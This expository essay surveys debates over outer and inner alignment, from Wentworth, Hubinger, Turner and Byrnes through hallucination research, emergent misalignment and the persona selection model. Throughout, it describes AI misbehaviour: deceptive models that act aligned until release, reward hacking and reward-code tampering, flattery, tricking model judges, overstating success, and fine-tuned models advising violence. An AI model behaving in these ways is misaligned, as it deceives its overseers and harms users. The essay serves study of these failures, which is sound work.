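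He also considers systems that keep learning after release. If some corrective feedback would have easily changed such a system's goals, he calls the failure an online outer one. If the goals would have survived a lot of correction, he attributes the failure to the earlier rewards or to inductive bias. He does not say whether "easily" means 10 parameter updates or 100,000, because he thinks the concept is useful as a spectrum. If someone insists on a boundary, he would ask whether better feedback could have changed the goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe.

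Shah concludes that people should stop classifying every failure as outer or inner. CoastRunners and CoinRun are easy to classify, but many other cases are not. He would keep the underlying ideas as parts of a plan. Developers would decide what good feedback is, build a process that supplies it, and then search for new situations where the AI would still act badly. Even in this plan, he would talk about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data instead of using the words "outer" and "inner".

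### Wentworth's argument

A more radical position is that most of what people call inner misalignment is really outer. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) argues this in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. He defines the optimal policy as

π* = argmax E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | π],

which is the policy π with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the situations in training. The argument then goes as follows:

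1. A training process is outer aligned if every policy that is optimal in training behaves well in use.
2. Suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly in use.
3. If the policy was optimal in training, then an optimal policy behaves badly, so the process was not outer aligned.
4. If the policy was not optimal in training, then the optimisation was imperfect.

It follows that if a process is outer aligned, only imperfect optimisation can lead to bad behaviour. The argument is valid whether or not the policy contains an optimiser. Wentworth remarks that it would work just as well with "silly beans" in place of "inner alignment".

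Wentworth's main example treats evolution as a training process that selected humans for reproductive fitness. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a willingness to use them did not reduce our ancestors' fitness. Wentworth calls birth control an outer alignment failure because fitness in that environment was a poor guide to fitness in the modern one. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted a little effort, but evolution never removed it. He calls that a true inner alignment failure because a better optimiser would have done so. LessWrong's reference page, *Inner Alignment*, however, uses birth control as its example of an inner failure.

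The coin runner, the standard example of inner misalignment, is also an outer failure by Wentworth's definition, because its policy could be optimal in training and still ignore the coin later. The same applies to a deceptive model that behaves perfectly until its release.

Inner alignment then covers little except cases where something exploits a weakness in the training algorithm. Wentworth compares these to "greedy genes". When an organism reproduces, chance normally decides which of its two copies of a gene it passes on, but some variants are passed on more than half the time and persist even though they make the organism somewhat less fit. He considers inner alignment conceptually easy in this sense because the solution is just to optimise fully, though nobody knows how to do that in practice.

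Ngo objected that, because training never matches the real world exactly, Wentworth's definition would count almost any dangerous behaviour that first appears after release as outer misalignment. Wentworth answered that training doesn't have to match the world as long as the system is robust to the differences that matter. Ngo thought they disagreed because Wentworth was judging an objective together with the training environment, while Ngo and others were judging the objective by itself. Ngo quoted several researchers who used "inner alignment" for systems that do well in training and go wrong afterwards, a case that Wentworth had classed as outer misalignment.

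Hubinger confirmed that he had meant the objective by itself, and that optimal performance included performance on inputs after release. A deceptive model must eventually misbehave on some input, so by this definition it cannot be optimal, and deception is never an outer failure. Nine days after Wentworth's post, Hubinger published *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which classifies deception as an inner failure if it requires a learned optimiser and as a failure of objective robustness otherwise. He also admitted that the 2019 paper on learned optimisation should probably have used separate names for the general problem and the narrow one.

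A model can make mistakes even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The discussion under Wentworth's post includes the example of a model that predicts cancer from MRI scans. With unlimited data, identical images would come from patients with and without cancer, and the model could only choose the more common answer. If the other answer is more common among the patients doctors use it on, the model will make mistakes. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger solves this by requiring the policy to be optimal for the environment the model actually experiences. This deliberately removes generalisation from the definition of outer alignment, but it also means that checking whether an objective is outer aligned involves considering everything the model might encounter.

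Shah wanted to avoid having to do that. He would call a reward outer aligned if it encourages good behaviour in the training situations, and a policy inner aligned if it behaves well in use. On this view, only inner alignment ultimately matters, and outer alignment is useful because it helps to achieve it. But the two definitions have to be adopted together. Shah gives the example of a simple grid world with a reward of +100 for stepping into lava. If there was no lava in training, the reward passes his test for outer alignment. If inner alignment meant only that the policy follows its reward, a policy that walks into lava whenever it can would count as inner aligned too.

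Wentworth later added a note accepting that the others' definitions were reasonable, although he found the names misleading. He revised his claim to say that outer alignment, full optimisation and the absence of generalisation error together guarantee alignment. Under this claim, the coin runner's behaviour is a generalisation error, which is roughly what most people had already called it.

### Reward hacking takes two

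Reward hacking is usually classified as outer misalignment, but it requires both a reward that can be exploited and a policy capable of exploiting it. The CoastRunners score was faulty from the start, but an agent that never found the lagoon might have raced around the course, and the fault would have gone unreported. Finding the lagoon would have done no harm if the score had rewarded only finishing the race.

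The same reward can therefore be safe with one agent and unsafe with a more capable one. Suppose the intended strategy earns 100 points and an exploit earns 120. An agent that can't discover the exploit gets 100, and a better explorer gets 120. The second agent is at least as good a learner, and it may have no wrong goal in any meaningful sense. It was trained to increase its score, and it did so more successfully. That is a good reason to blame the reward in the boat's case, since developers generally want their agents to be good at finding high-scoring strategies.

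The environment can be at fault too. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers needed a ramp, and the hiders learned to use a glitch in the physics to throw it out of the playing area. The reward encouraged the hiders to win, as intended. One could add a penalty for removing ramps, but fixing the simulator seems more natural and wouldn't require changing the reward or the agents' goals.

A failure can fit both categories when a habit of exploiting rewards spreads. Shah, Irpan and colleagues cite an experiment in which flawed feedback taught language models to flatter users, but the models' step from flattery to tampering with the reward code depended on how they generalised. The whole sequence is outer under the rule that any bad training feedback makes a failure outer. An MIT course on AI safety nevertheless covers misbehaviour that emerges from reward hacking in *Week 3*, its session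 on inner alignment. Both classifications are defensible, because the misbehaviour started with flawed feedback and spread through generalisation.

### Turner's case against the two-step plan

Shah wanted to keep the distinction to organise a plan. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already said in an interview that he mostly used the terms for a two-step strategy, in which developers first create an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that this is a bad strategy.

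Turner's first objection is that such a system would pursue high scores rather than the outcome they are meant to measure. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and then train the AI to pursue only high estimates. The AI will make diamonds if that is the easiest way to get a high estimate, but it has an incentive to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that objectives for real-world tasks will have such weak points, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent AI would be searching through them. Success at the inner step would therefore make the outer step harder, because the score has to be more accurate when the AI pursues it more single-mindedly.

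Turner also thinks the strategy misunderstands what a loss function does. In training, a loss or reward changes the network's parameters, which strengthens some computations over others. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. If an agent gets a reward for putting away rubbish, training reinforces whatever computations led it to do so. These may amount to a liking for tidy rooms, and they need not include a desire for reward. A reward that would be disastrous if an AI optimised it directly might therefore still produce good values.

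Turner offers human beings as evidence. He argues that people didn't acquire their values by adopting the objective of a flawless grader, and that human values are themselves inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry. He adds that researchers have not found a safe objective even for tasks as simple as duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. He takes their lack of success as some evidence against the framing, but concedes that it also raises the odds that alignment is hard for anyone who keeps the framing. The human example shows that decent values can arise without a perfect grader, but developers would have to produce them on purpose, in a very different kind of system.

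Turner is criticising a strategy for building AI, and he says his criticism doesn't apply equally to every version of the distinction. The criticism still matters for classification, because schemes that compare a system with its training objective treat any mismatch as a defect. If a model learned to be honest from a reward that occasionally favoured flattery, these schemes would count its honesty as a defect, even though everyone should welcome it. Ngo avoids this problem by counting competent, low-reward behaviour as inner misalignment only when it is also undesirable, so someone has to judge the behaviour directly as well as compare it with the reward.

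### Where Byrnes thinks the distinction works

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, endorses Turner's title but defends the distinction for one type of system, a future AGI trained by model-based, actor-critic reinforcement learning with a "behaviourist" reward. A model-based agent has learned to predict what will happen, so it can consider a plan before acting on it. An actor-critic agent pairs a policy with a critic that estimates future reward, as the CoinRun agents did. A behaviourist reward depends only on what the agent does, not on what it thinks. The chess version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has such a reward, with +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for suffering it and 0 for a draw.

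There are two places for things to go wrong in such an agent, because it uses the critic's estimates to choose between plans, and the reward function only corrects those estimates afterwards. The two can disagree, as they did in CoinRun. Byrnes therefore separates two kinds of failure:

- **Outer:** the agent did the wrong thing and got rewarded anyway, or did the right thing and got punished.
- **Inner:** the agent did the right thing for the wrong reasons and got rewarded anyway, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and got punished.

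This gives Shah's quiz a definite answer. Both scenarios are inner failures, because the programmers in each rewarded only code that really was useful. Developers can also use it to decide when to stop adjusting the reward. If the reward already tracks the intended behaviour exactly, replacing it with another behaviourist reward can only make things worse, so they have to change something else, such as the training environment.

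The answer depends on the reward being behaviourist. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses rewards that depend on what an AI is thinking, with human social instincts as his example. If developers could penalise deceptive thoughts, a reward that overlooked them would be faulty, and the second scenario would count as outer. The same change occurred in the table when good feedback had to take the AI's reasons into account. In any case, Byrnes doesn't expect the two problems to have separate solutions. He thinks interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could connect the designers' intentions directly with the system's goals.

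In an exchange about this definition, another commenter suggested that a perfect reward would make inner alignment unnecessary, and imagined an oracle that could rate every action. Byrnes asked how the oracle would rate the word "The" at the start of a sentence, since the answer depends on what the AI plans to say next. An AI that tried things at random and undid whatever the oracle rejected would be safe, but only because it did not plan. If the AI did plan, it could behave innocently until it had a chance to delete the oracle.

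The commenter gave up that example but kept another objection that is harder to answer. Since many goals can fit the same training rewards, it may be misleading to speak of an AI "internalising" the true reward, as if there were only one thing to internalise. Byrnes agreed in substance. He classes such cases as inner misalignment and calls them ambiguity in the reward signal. For example, a person who rewards an AI by pressing a button might be teaching it to value either their approval or the button press. If the two always occur together, the rewards fit both goals equally well.

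### Five inner causes and two outer ones

More categories might seem to be the obvious remedy. *A misalignment taxonomy*, a later post from the same circle of forums, keeps the outer and inner headings and divides them by cause. It lists five inner causes:

- **Precocious:** partway through training, a half-formed optimiser already cares about something outside training. It realises this and protects its goal, for instance by pretending to be aligned.
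- **Perfect-correlate:** the system adopts something that always accompanied the objective in training. It might pursue the output of one particular file of code instead of what that code was meant to measure.
- **Gradient:** the signal that adjusts the parameters is biased, so that it leads the system towards something other than the objective.
- **Overfit:** the system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goals don't, for mundane reasons that more training examples or a smaller model should fix.
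- **Underfit:** the system doesn't follow the objective even in training, which a larger model or longer training should fix.

There are two outer causes. In capabilities-based misalignment, rewards for getting results overwhelm the training meant to make a system behave well. In volition-based misalignment, that training rewards the wrong things because graders make mistakes, lack time or don't represent the right people. An appendix adds "human misalignment" for cases where the developers intended the wrong goal.

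The list is more useful than a plain pair of categories for choosing a repair, since overfitting and underfitting call for opposite changes to the size of the model. It is less good at keeping the categories separate, and the post says that the causes may overlap. The coin runner could be a perfect-correlate case, because the coin and the end of the level always went together, or equally an overfitting case, because a little more variety in the levels largely fixed it.

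The old dispute came up again in the comments, where one reader considered gradient misalignment a type of outer misalignment. The author agreed that its place wasn't obvious but kept it under inner misalignment, because it can make a system fail to match its objective. The author argued that if a badly specified gradient counts as a specification error, every other inner failure could too, since one can always say that the developers failed to specify the right training. The reader also proposed another inner category for cases where the examples and the reward are good but the optimisation introduces a harmful bias. The author would put those under perfect-correlate misalignment, guessing that the biased goal would in practice be some correlate of the intended one.

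A bug in the TRL library made the parameter updates wrong whatever the reward. If a model had learned a bad goal as a result, the failure would count as gradient misalignment under the taxonomy, and therefore as inner. Wentworth would call it imperfect optimisation. A reader might call it outer, as an error in what the developers specified. The repair would be the same in each case, which is to fix the bug and train the model again.

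## Models trained to predict rather than to earn reward

Most of the systems in these disputes act and receive rewards, but a language model learns much of what it can do by predicting text, and an image classifier may never receive a reward at all. People who call such models outer or inner misaligned usually treat the model's predictions as its policy and low loss as high reward. This is mathematically valid, but whether the two categories still sort failures usefully depends on the model.

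### A scan classifier moves to another hospital

Suppose a network is trained to estimate the probability of cancer from medical scans, using correct labels from biopsies. If the labels had instead recorded which patients received treatment, the fault would be outer, because low loss would mean predicting the wrong thing. If the clinic had used a special scanner for patients it already suspected of having cancer, the network might have learned to recognise the scanner instead of the tumour. That would be an inner fault in the broad sense, similar to the one in CoinRun. The repairs are similar to those for models trained on reward, with the first fault requiring new labels and the second more varied scans.

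Suppose the labels are right, the network uses the right part of the image, and the only thing that changes is who gets scanned. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only two possible images, one with a smudge and one without. At every hospital, the smudge appears in 60% of patients with cancer and 10% of patients without it.

| | Screening clinic | Specialist hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
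| Patients with cancer | 50 | 400 |
| Smudge and cancer | 30 | 240 |
| Smudge, no cancer | 95 | 60 |
| Chance of cancer, given a smudge | 24% | 80% |

During training at the clinic, the same smudged image comes with two different labels. If the network outputs a probability p of cancer, its average loss on smudged scans is

L(p) = −0.24 ln p − 0.76 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.24, where it is about 0.55. No further training can reduce it, because nothing in the image separates the 30 patients from the 95. At the specialist hospital, an output of 0.24 costs about 1.20, while an output of 0.80 would cost only 0.50. If the doctors want a plain yes or no, the network answers "no cancer" for every smudge. That answer is wrong for 24% of smudges at the clinic and 80% at the hospital.

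The MRI example in the debate over Wentworth's argument showed that more data from the clinic would not help. Real scans are so detailed that a finite collection is unlikely to contain the same image twice, so a network could in principle memorise every label and score perfectly. But a network that generalises has to treat similar images alike, and the same calculation applies to any images it cannot tell apart.

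This is an inner failure under Shah's rule about feedback, since all the labels were correct, but an outer one under Wentworth's definition, since the best possible model for the clinic does badly at the hospital. The translation therefore works about as well here as it does for game-playing agents, and the same disagreement arises. The translation does show that nobody needs to relabel the scans. But neither "inner" nor "outer" suggests the easiest repair, which is to adjust the network's estimates for the higher rate of cancer at the hospital, with no new training. The network had no wrong goal, and its estimate was right for the clinic's patients. The odds of cancer for a smudge at the clinic are 6 to 19. Multiplying them by 12.67, the factor by which the overall odds of cancer are higher at the hospital, gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

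### Whether anyone wanted a text predictor

The same thing happens with text, because the same opening words can continue in different ways. Suppose 60 web pages state that a shop accepts returns of sale goods for fourteen days, and 40 outdated pages, worded identically up to the number of days, give thirty. A perfect predictor would assign "thirty" a probability of 40%, and any other probability would increase its loss. A base model, which is a language model with only this predictive training, can therefore predict text perfectly and still produce text that nobody wants, including old refund rules, insults and scams.

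When a model trained to predict text writes scams, the failure can easily be classed as outer misalignment. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, quotes Ouyang and colleagues as saying that alignment problems arise because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The failure also counts as outer misalignment under Hubinger's test, since even an optimal predictor would write the scams.

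Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state in *The Persona Selection Model* that AI developers don't ultimately want predictive models. Developers train for prediction because predicting well requires other abilities. A model needs a method for multiplying to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs the rules of chess to continue records of varied chess games. On this view, prediction is a way to build a capable network, and later training is supposed to supply the behaviour developers want.

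If prediction counts as the objective, every base model is outer misaligned, so the label can't distinguish one failure from another. If only the later training counts, a falsehood that a model learned from the web is classed as a failure of the later training to remove it. That description is sometimes fair, but it omits where the falsehood came from.

"Inner" is harder to apply. Under the 2019 definition, a model that contains no optimiser has no objective of its own to compare with the loss. A base model as a whole may contain no optimiser and still write convincing dialogue for a character who plans and schemes. One could call the character the learned optimiser, but if a schemer fits the story, writing one is accurate prediction. The model's behaviour is then consistent with the loss, even though the character has an unpleasant goal. The broader reading of "inner" as bad generalisation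 avoids this problem, but it also covers the scan classifier and much else.

Some people conclude that the terms should be used only for reinforcement learning. Advocates of teaching good behaviour through pretraining data argue that reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it strengthens any behaviour that the rater overvalues, as it did with the boat in the lagoon. Prediction, they say, involves no such search. If 1% of the training text shows bad behaviour, a good predictor should behave badly about 1% of the time in similar situations, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so more often. On this view, developers are left with the familiar task of choosing good data.

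Defenders of the terms can answer that the 2019 definitions mention only a training algorithm and the criterion it uses to compare models, and a loss is such a criterion. They can also point to Gopher, which asked needless questions about 6 + 2, a failure that resembled goal misgeneralisation even though no reward was involved. The definitions do cover prediction, but much of the worry behind them was about systems that search for high scores, and training a predictor does not involve that search. Two kinds of failure seen in language models make it clearer how much is lost when the terms are applied to predictors.

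### False statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

False training text is an obvious cause, but the paper shows that models would make false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true. The proof compares writing with judging. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test for the judge is a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half of it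 random errors. If the judge misclassifies a share err_iiv of them ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), the share of errors in the model's own writing satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training distribution does.

Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the data, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of its test. Since δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, which is almost the same as the actual rate of 364/365.

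Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after predictive training. If it were large, rescaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A model that always answers "I don't know" would avoid errors but predict text poorly.

The paper also derives a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning relies on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of things seen only once in a sample. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models rarely get it wrong. The result assumes that answers are random and independent, which suits birthdays better than most knowledge.

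Some false statements come from the model's limitations. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word's spelling follows a rule. The model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D. A better model can fix this kind of error, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down, such as some people's birthdays.

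The outer and inner labels don't help much with the birthday example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would not produce falsehoods. Hubinger's test assumes unlimited data, so by that test the objective is not at fault here. The model hasn't adopted a different objective either, since calibrated guessing keeps its loss low when data are limited. One could call this an outer failure because the loss favours guessing, or an inner one because true examples led to false statements. Both descriptions leave out how often each fact appears in the data, which is what predicts the error rate.

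They also assume that the loss is related to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier mathematical framework, a fact is a statement that the document distribution can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia.

Later training reduces false statements but has not eliminated them, and the 2025 paper attributes their persistence to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a date with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining. The paper proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. For example,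 the instructions could be to answer only if more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for mistakes. At t = 0.75 a mistake loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence.

The 2026 paper gives evidence that scoring models by accuracy discourages better behaviour. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

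This part of the explanation resembles an ordinary outer failure because a score rewards the wrong thing, but that score need not be used in any training run. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers use benchmark results to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a faulty score can still influence which models people choose. A scheme that compares a model only with its own loss leaves out this influence. The argument also doesn't imply that falsehoods are unavoidable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can always abstain.

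### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on bad examples in one narrow subject leads to bad behaviour on many others, which is further from what the model was learning than false statements about birthdays are. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code containing a security hole, with no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as one would expect.

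The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out the incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned one did 20% of the time. It recommended that AI enslave humans, and suggested that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

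The comparisons are more informative than the headline rate:

- Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply with them, but did not cause the same broad misbehaviour.
- The same insecure code had no such effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

The last comparison is the most striking, because the answers were identical and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that an answer's implied intent matters as well as its content.

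The effect doesn't depend on code or on earlier safety training. The researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a model on the numbers, many of which were like 666 and 911. That model also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions resembled the training format. Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect too, at a higher rate than the version trained to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, however, the base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put the questions inside a piece of code, which made insecure code hard to distinguish from misaligned answers.

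The outer reading is that the developers supplied bad examples and got bad behaviour. This explains the insecure code and distinguishes the secret security holes from the ones a teacher asked for, but it doesn't explain the advice to hire a hitman, since no example encouraged advice of that kind. The inner reading is that the model generalised badly. It did, but goal misgeneralisation involves competent pursuit of some goal, and it is hard to name one that insecure code and praise for Nazis both serve. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed" and consider it a different kind of failure from both goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking. They also caution that a model's answers to their questions may not predict how much harm it could do in practice.

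These results limit the claim that a predictor's behaviour matches its training data. The claim may hold on inputs like the training examples, where this model did write insecure code. On other inputs, the content of the examples was a poor guide to the model's output.

The problem also arises in models trained to earn reward. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect information or vulnerable code. The model became broadly misaligned, most strongly in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The two categories fit this failure poorly even when there is a reward, so the poor fit can't be blamed on translating reward into loss.

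### Training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe an alternative they call the persona selection model. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a network must represent the people in them, including their beliefs, aims and habits. On this view, pretraining therefore produces something like an author with a large cast of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers the user. The researchers say the idea is not original to them.

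Under this model, fine-tuning on an example with input x and output y should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on such examples should make the Assistant more malicious or careless in general. Training on insecure code that the user requested should not have this effect, because someone who writes it is only being helpful. The same reasoning applies to a language model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

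Evidence from inside networks supports this account. OpenAI's researchers studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler patterns. One pattern became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave. Weakening it nearly eliminated misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but had less effect in those fine-tuned on bad legal advice. Training on just 120 examples of secure code returned the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0%. This is easier to explain if the model returned to a familiar character than if it relearned how to behave.

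Marks and colleagues add examples from everyday behaviour. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Its later training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips.

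In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning on answers written in an evil character with fine-tuning on answers that were merely incorrect. The evil answers produced far more misalignment and left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, while the incorrect answers lowered those scores. The first result is unsurprising, since the evil answers contained the malice that the misalignment test measured. The second is better evidence because it shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without removing its knowledge.

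Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Adjusting a small set of added parameters gave 3.4% misaligned answers, and adjusting all the parameters gave 0.3%. Since the examples imply the same character in both cases, the choice of character can't depend on the examples alone. Removing the persona pattern reduced misalignment in one model from 21% to 10%, but steering another model away from it during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. The pattern does affect behaviour, but suppressing it doesn't reliably reduce misalignment.

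In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate number sequences, then removed those containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the rest could still make it misaligned, though it is hard to see what anyone could infer from the remaining sequences about the character of the model that wrote them. Some fine-tuned models also give harmful answers while describing themselves as well aligned, so any character they have would be inconsistent.

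Marks and colleagues discuss other cases that are awkward for their theory, such as models that claim 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or obey a harmful request because someone attached a string of gibberish. They attribute these to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as a character may get a fact wrong because the author doesn't know it. This explanation is reasonable for the miscounted letters and the unseen birthdays, where the network lacks the knowledge or skill whichever character it portrays. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because one can attribute almost any unhumanlike behaviour to poor portrayal.

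Researchers are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network might have aims of its own and only play the part. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator, so that any goals belong to the characters. An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the purest form of the simulator view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't speaking. The model was given an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and planning to poison a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference across similar tests.

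Reinforcement learning can also train a network that has never seen a human example to play chess and Go skillfully, so goals do not have to come from characters. Marks and colleagues think that much larger amounts of later training might weaken the role of personas, though they had not noticed this during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, calls persona theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave in future, and a risky basis for a safety plan.

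Under the persona model, classifying a failure depends on which character the training examples suggest, rather than on whether the loss was right. That often points to a different repair. Developers can leave insecure code in the training examples unchanged and rewrite the request so that it asks for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. But the persona model also allows for failures that no character commits. Suppose that a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and that training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice on most subjects and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then conceal information it could give as Alice, but neither character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice never answers questions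 about them.

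## Sorting failures by the training signal

Developers usually score a chatbot in several ways during training. In August 2026, Steven Byrnes proposed sorting chatbot failures by which of these training signals produced them. His post, *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, distinguishes four signals for large language models (LLMs) and predicts a different kind of misbehaviour from each. It covers only what models do and leaves open whether they have hidden motives. Byrnes warns that he isn't a heavy user of LLMs and relies on other people's reports of their behaviour.

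| Training signal | What scores well | Predicted misbehaviour | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Predicting the next token | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Bing's Sydney chatbot |
| Human approval | A reply that people prefer | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Automatic checking | Output that passes a program's test | Ruthless pursuit of a pass | Models that broke into real systems during tests |
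| Approval by another model | Output that a model judges to be good | Tricking the judge | Models that overstate their success |

Byrnes observes that a network with random parameters is useless but not misaligned. So if a model flatters people or picks fights, something must have caused that particular behaviour, most likely one of the stages of training. He expects that the more developers use a training signal, the more of its typical misbehaviour they will get. One model can show several kinds of misbehaviour.

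### Imitation and its sources

Byrnes argues that a model trained to predict text, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, will show roughly the same kinds and amount of misbehavior as that text contains. Much of the text is by people and about people, so any human vice can appear. His main example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Its replies were defensive, jealous and spiteful, and it tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. According to Byrnes, Sydney had no reinforcement learning, which would leave imitation as the only one of the four signals that could explain its behavior.

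A reader objected that imitation may explain the kind of thing Sydney said, but not why Sydney was so much worse than other models of the time. The objection is good because those models had presumably learned from similar text. The difference might lie in the fine-tuning examples, in Microsoft's instructions to the chatbot or in the length of the conversations. Byrnes's category doesn't help to choose between these explanations, and only the fine-tuning examples are part of a training signal.

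Byrnes also puts emergent misalignment under imitation, since the original experiments used supervised fine-tuning. But rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers in reinforcement learning produced it too, so the behavior being trained seems to matter more than the type of training signal.

Distillation, the common practice of fine-tuning one model on another's outputs, is harder to classify. When a reader asked where it belonged, Byrnes replied that the student will copy whatever is in the examples. If the teacher learned ruthless shortcuts from an automatic checker, a student that only imitates the teacher's transcripts can learn them too. Classifying the student's failure therefore requires knowing which signals shaped the teacher. Reading the examples may not reveal this, since a misaligned model has passed on its misalignment through innocuous-looking number sequences.

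Byrnes agrees that imitation looks like the least frightening signal, because developers can in principle change the text. He says they added the other signals because models trained mostly by imitation weren't as capable as the developers wanted.

### Human approval and flattery

To train a chatbot on human approval, developers ask people which of two replies to the same prompt is better. They use the choices either to adjust the chatbot directly or to train a reward model that then scores the chatbot's replies. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

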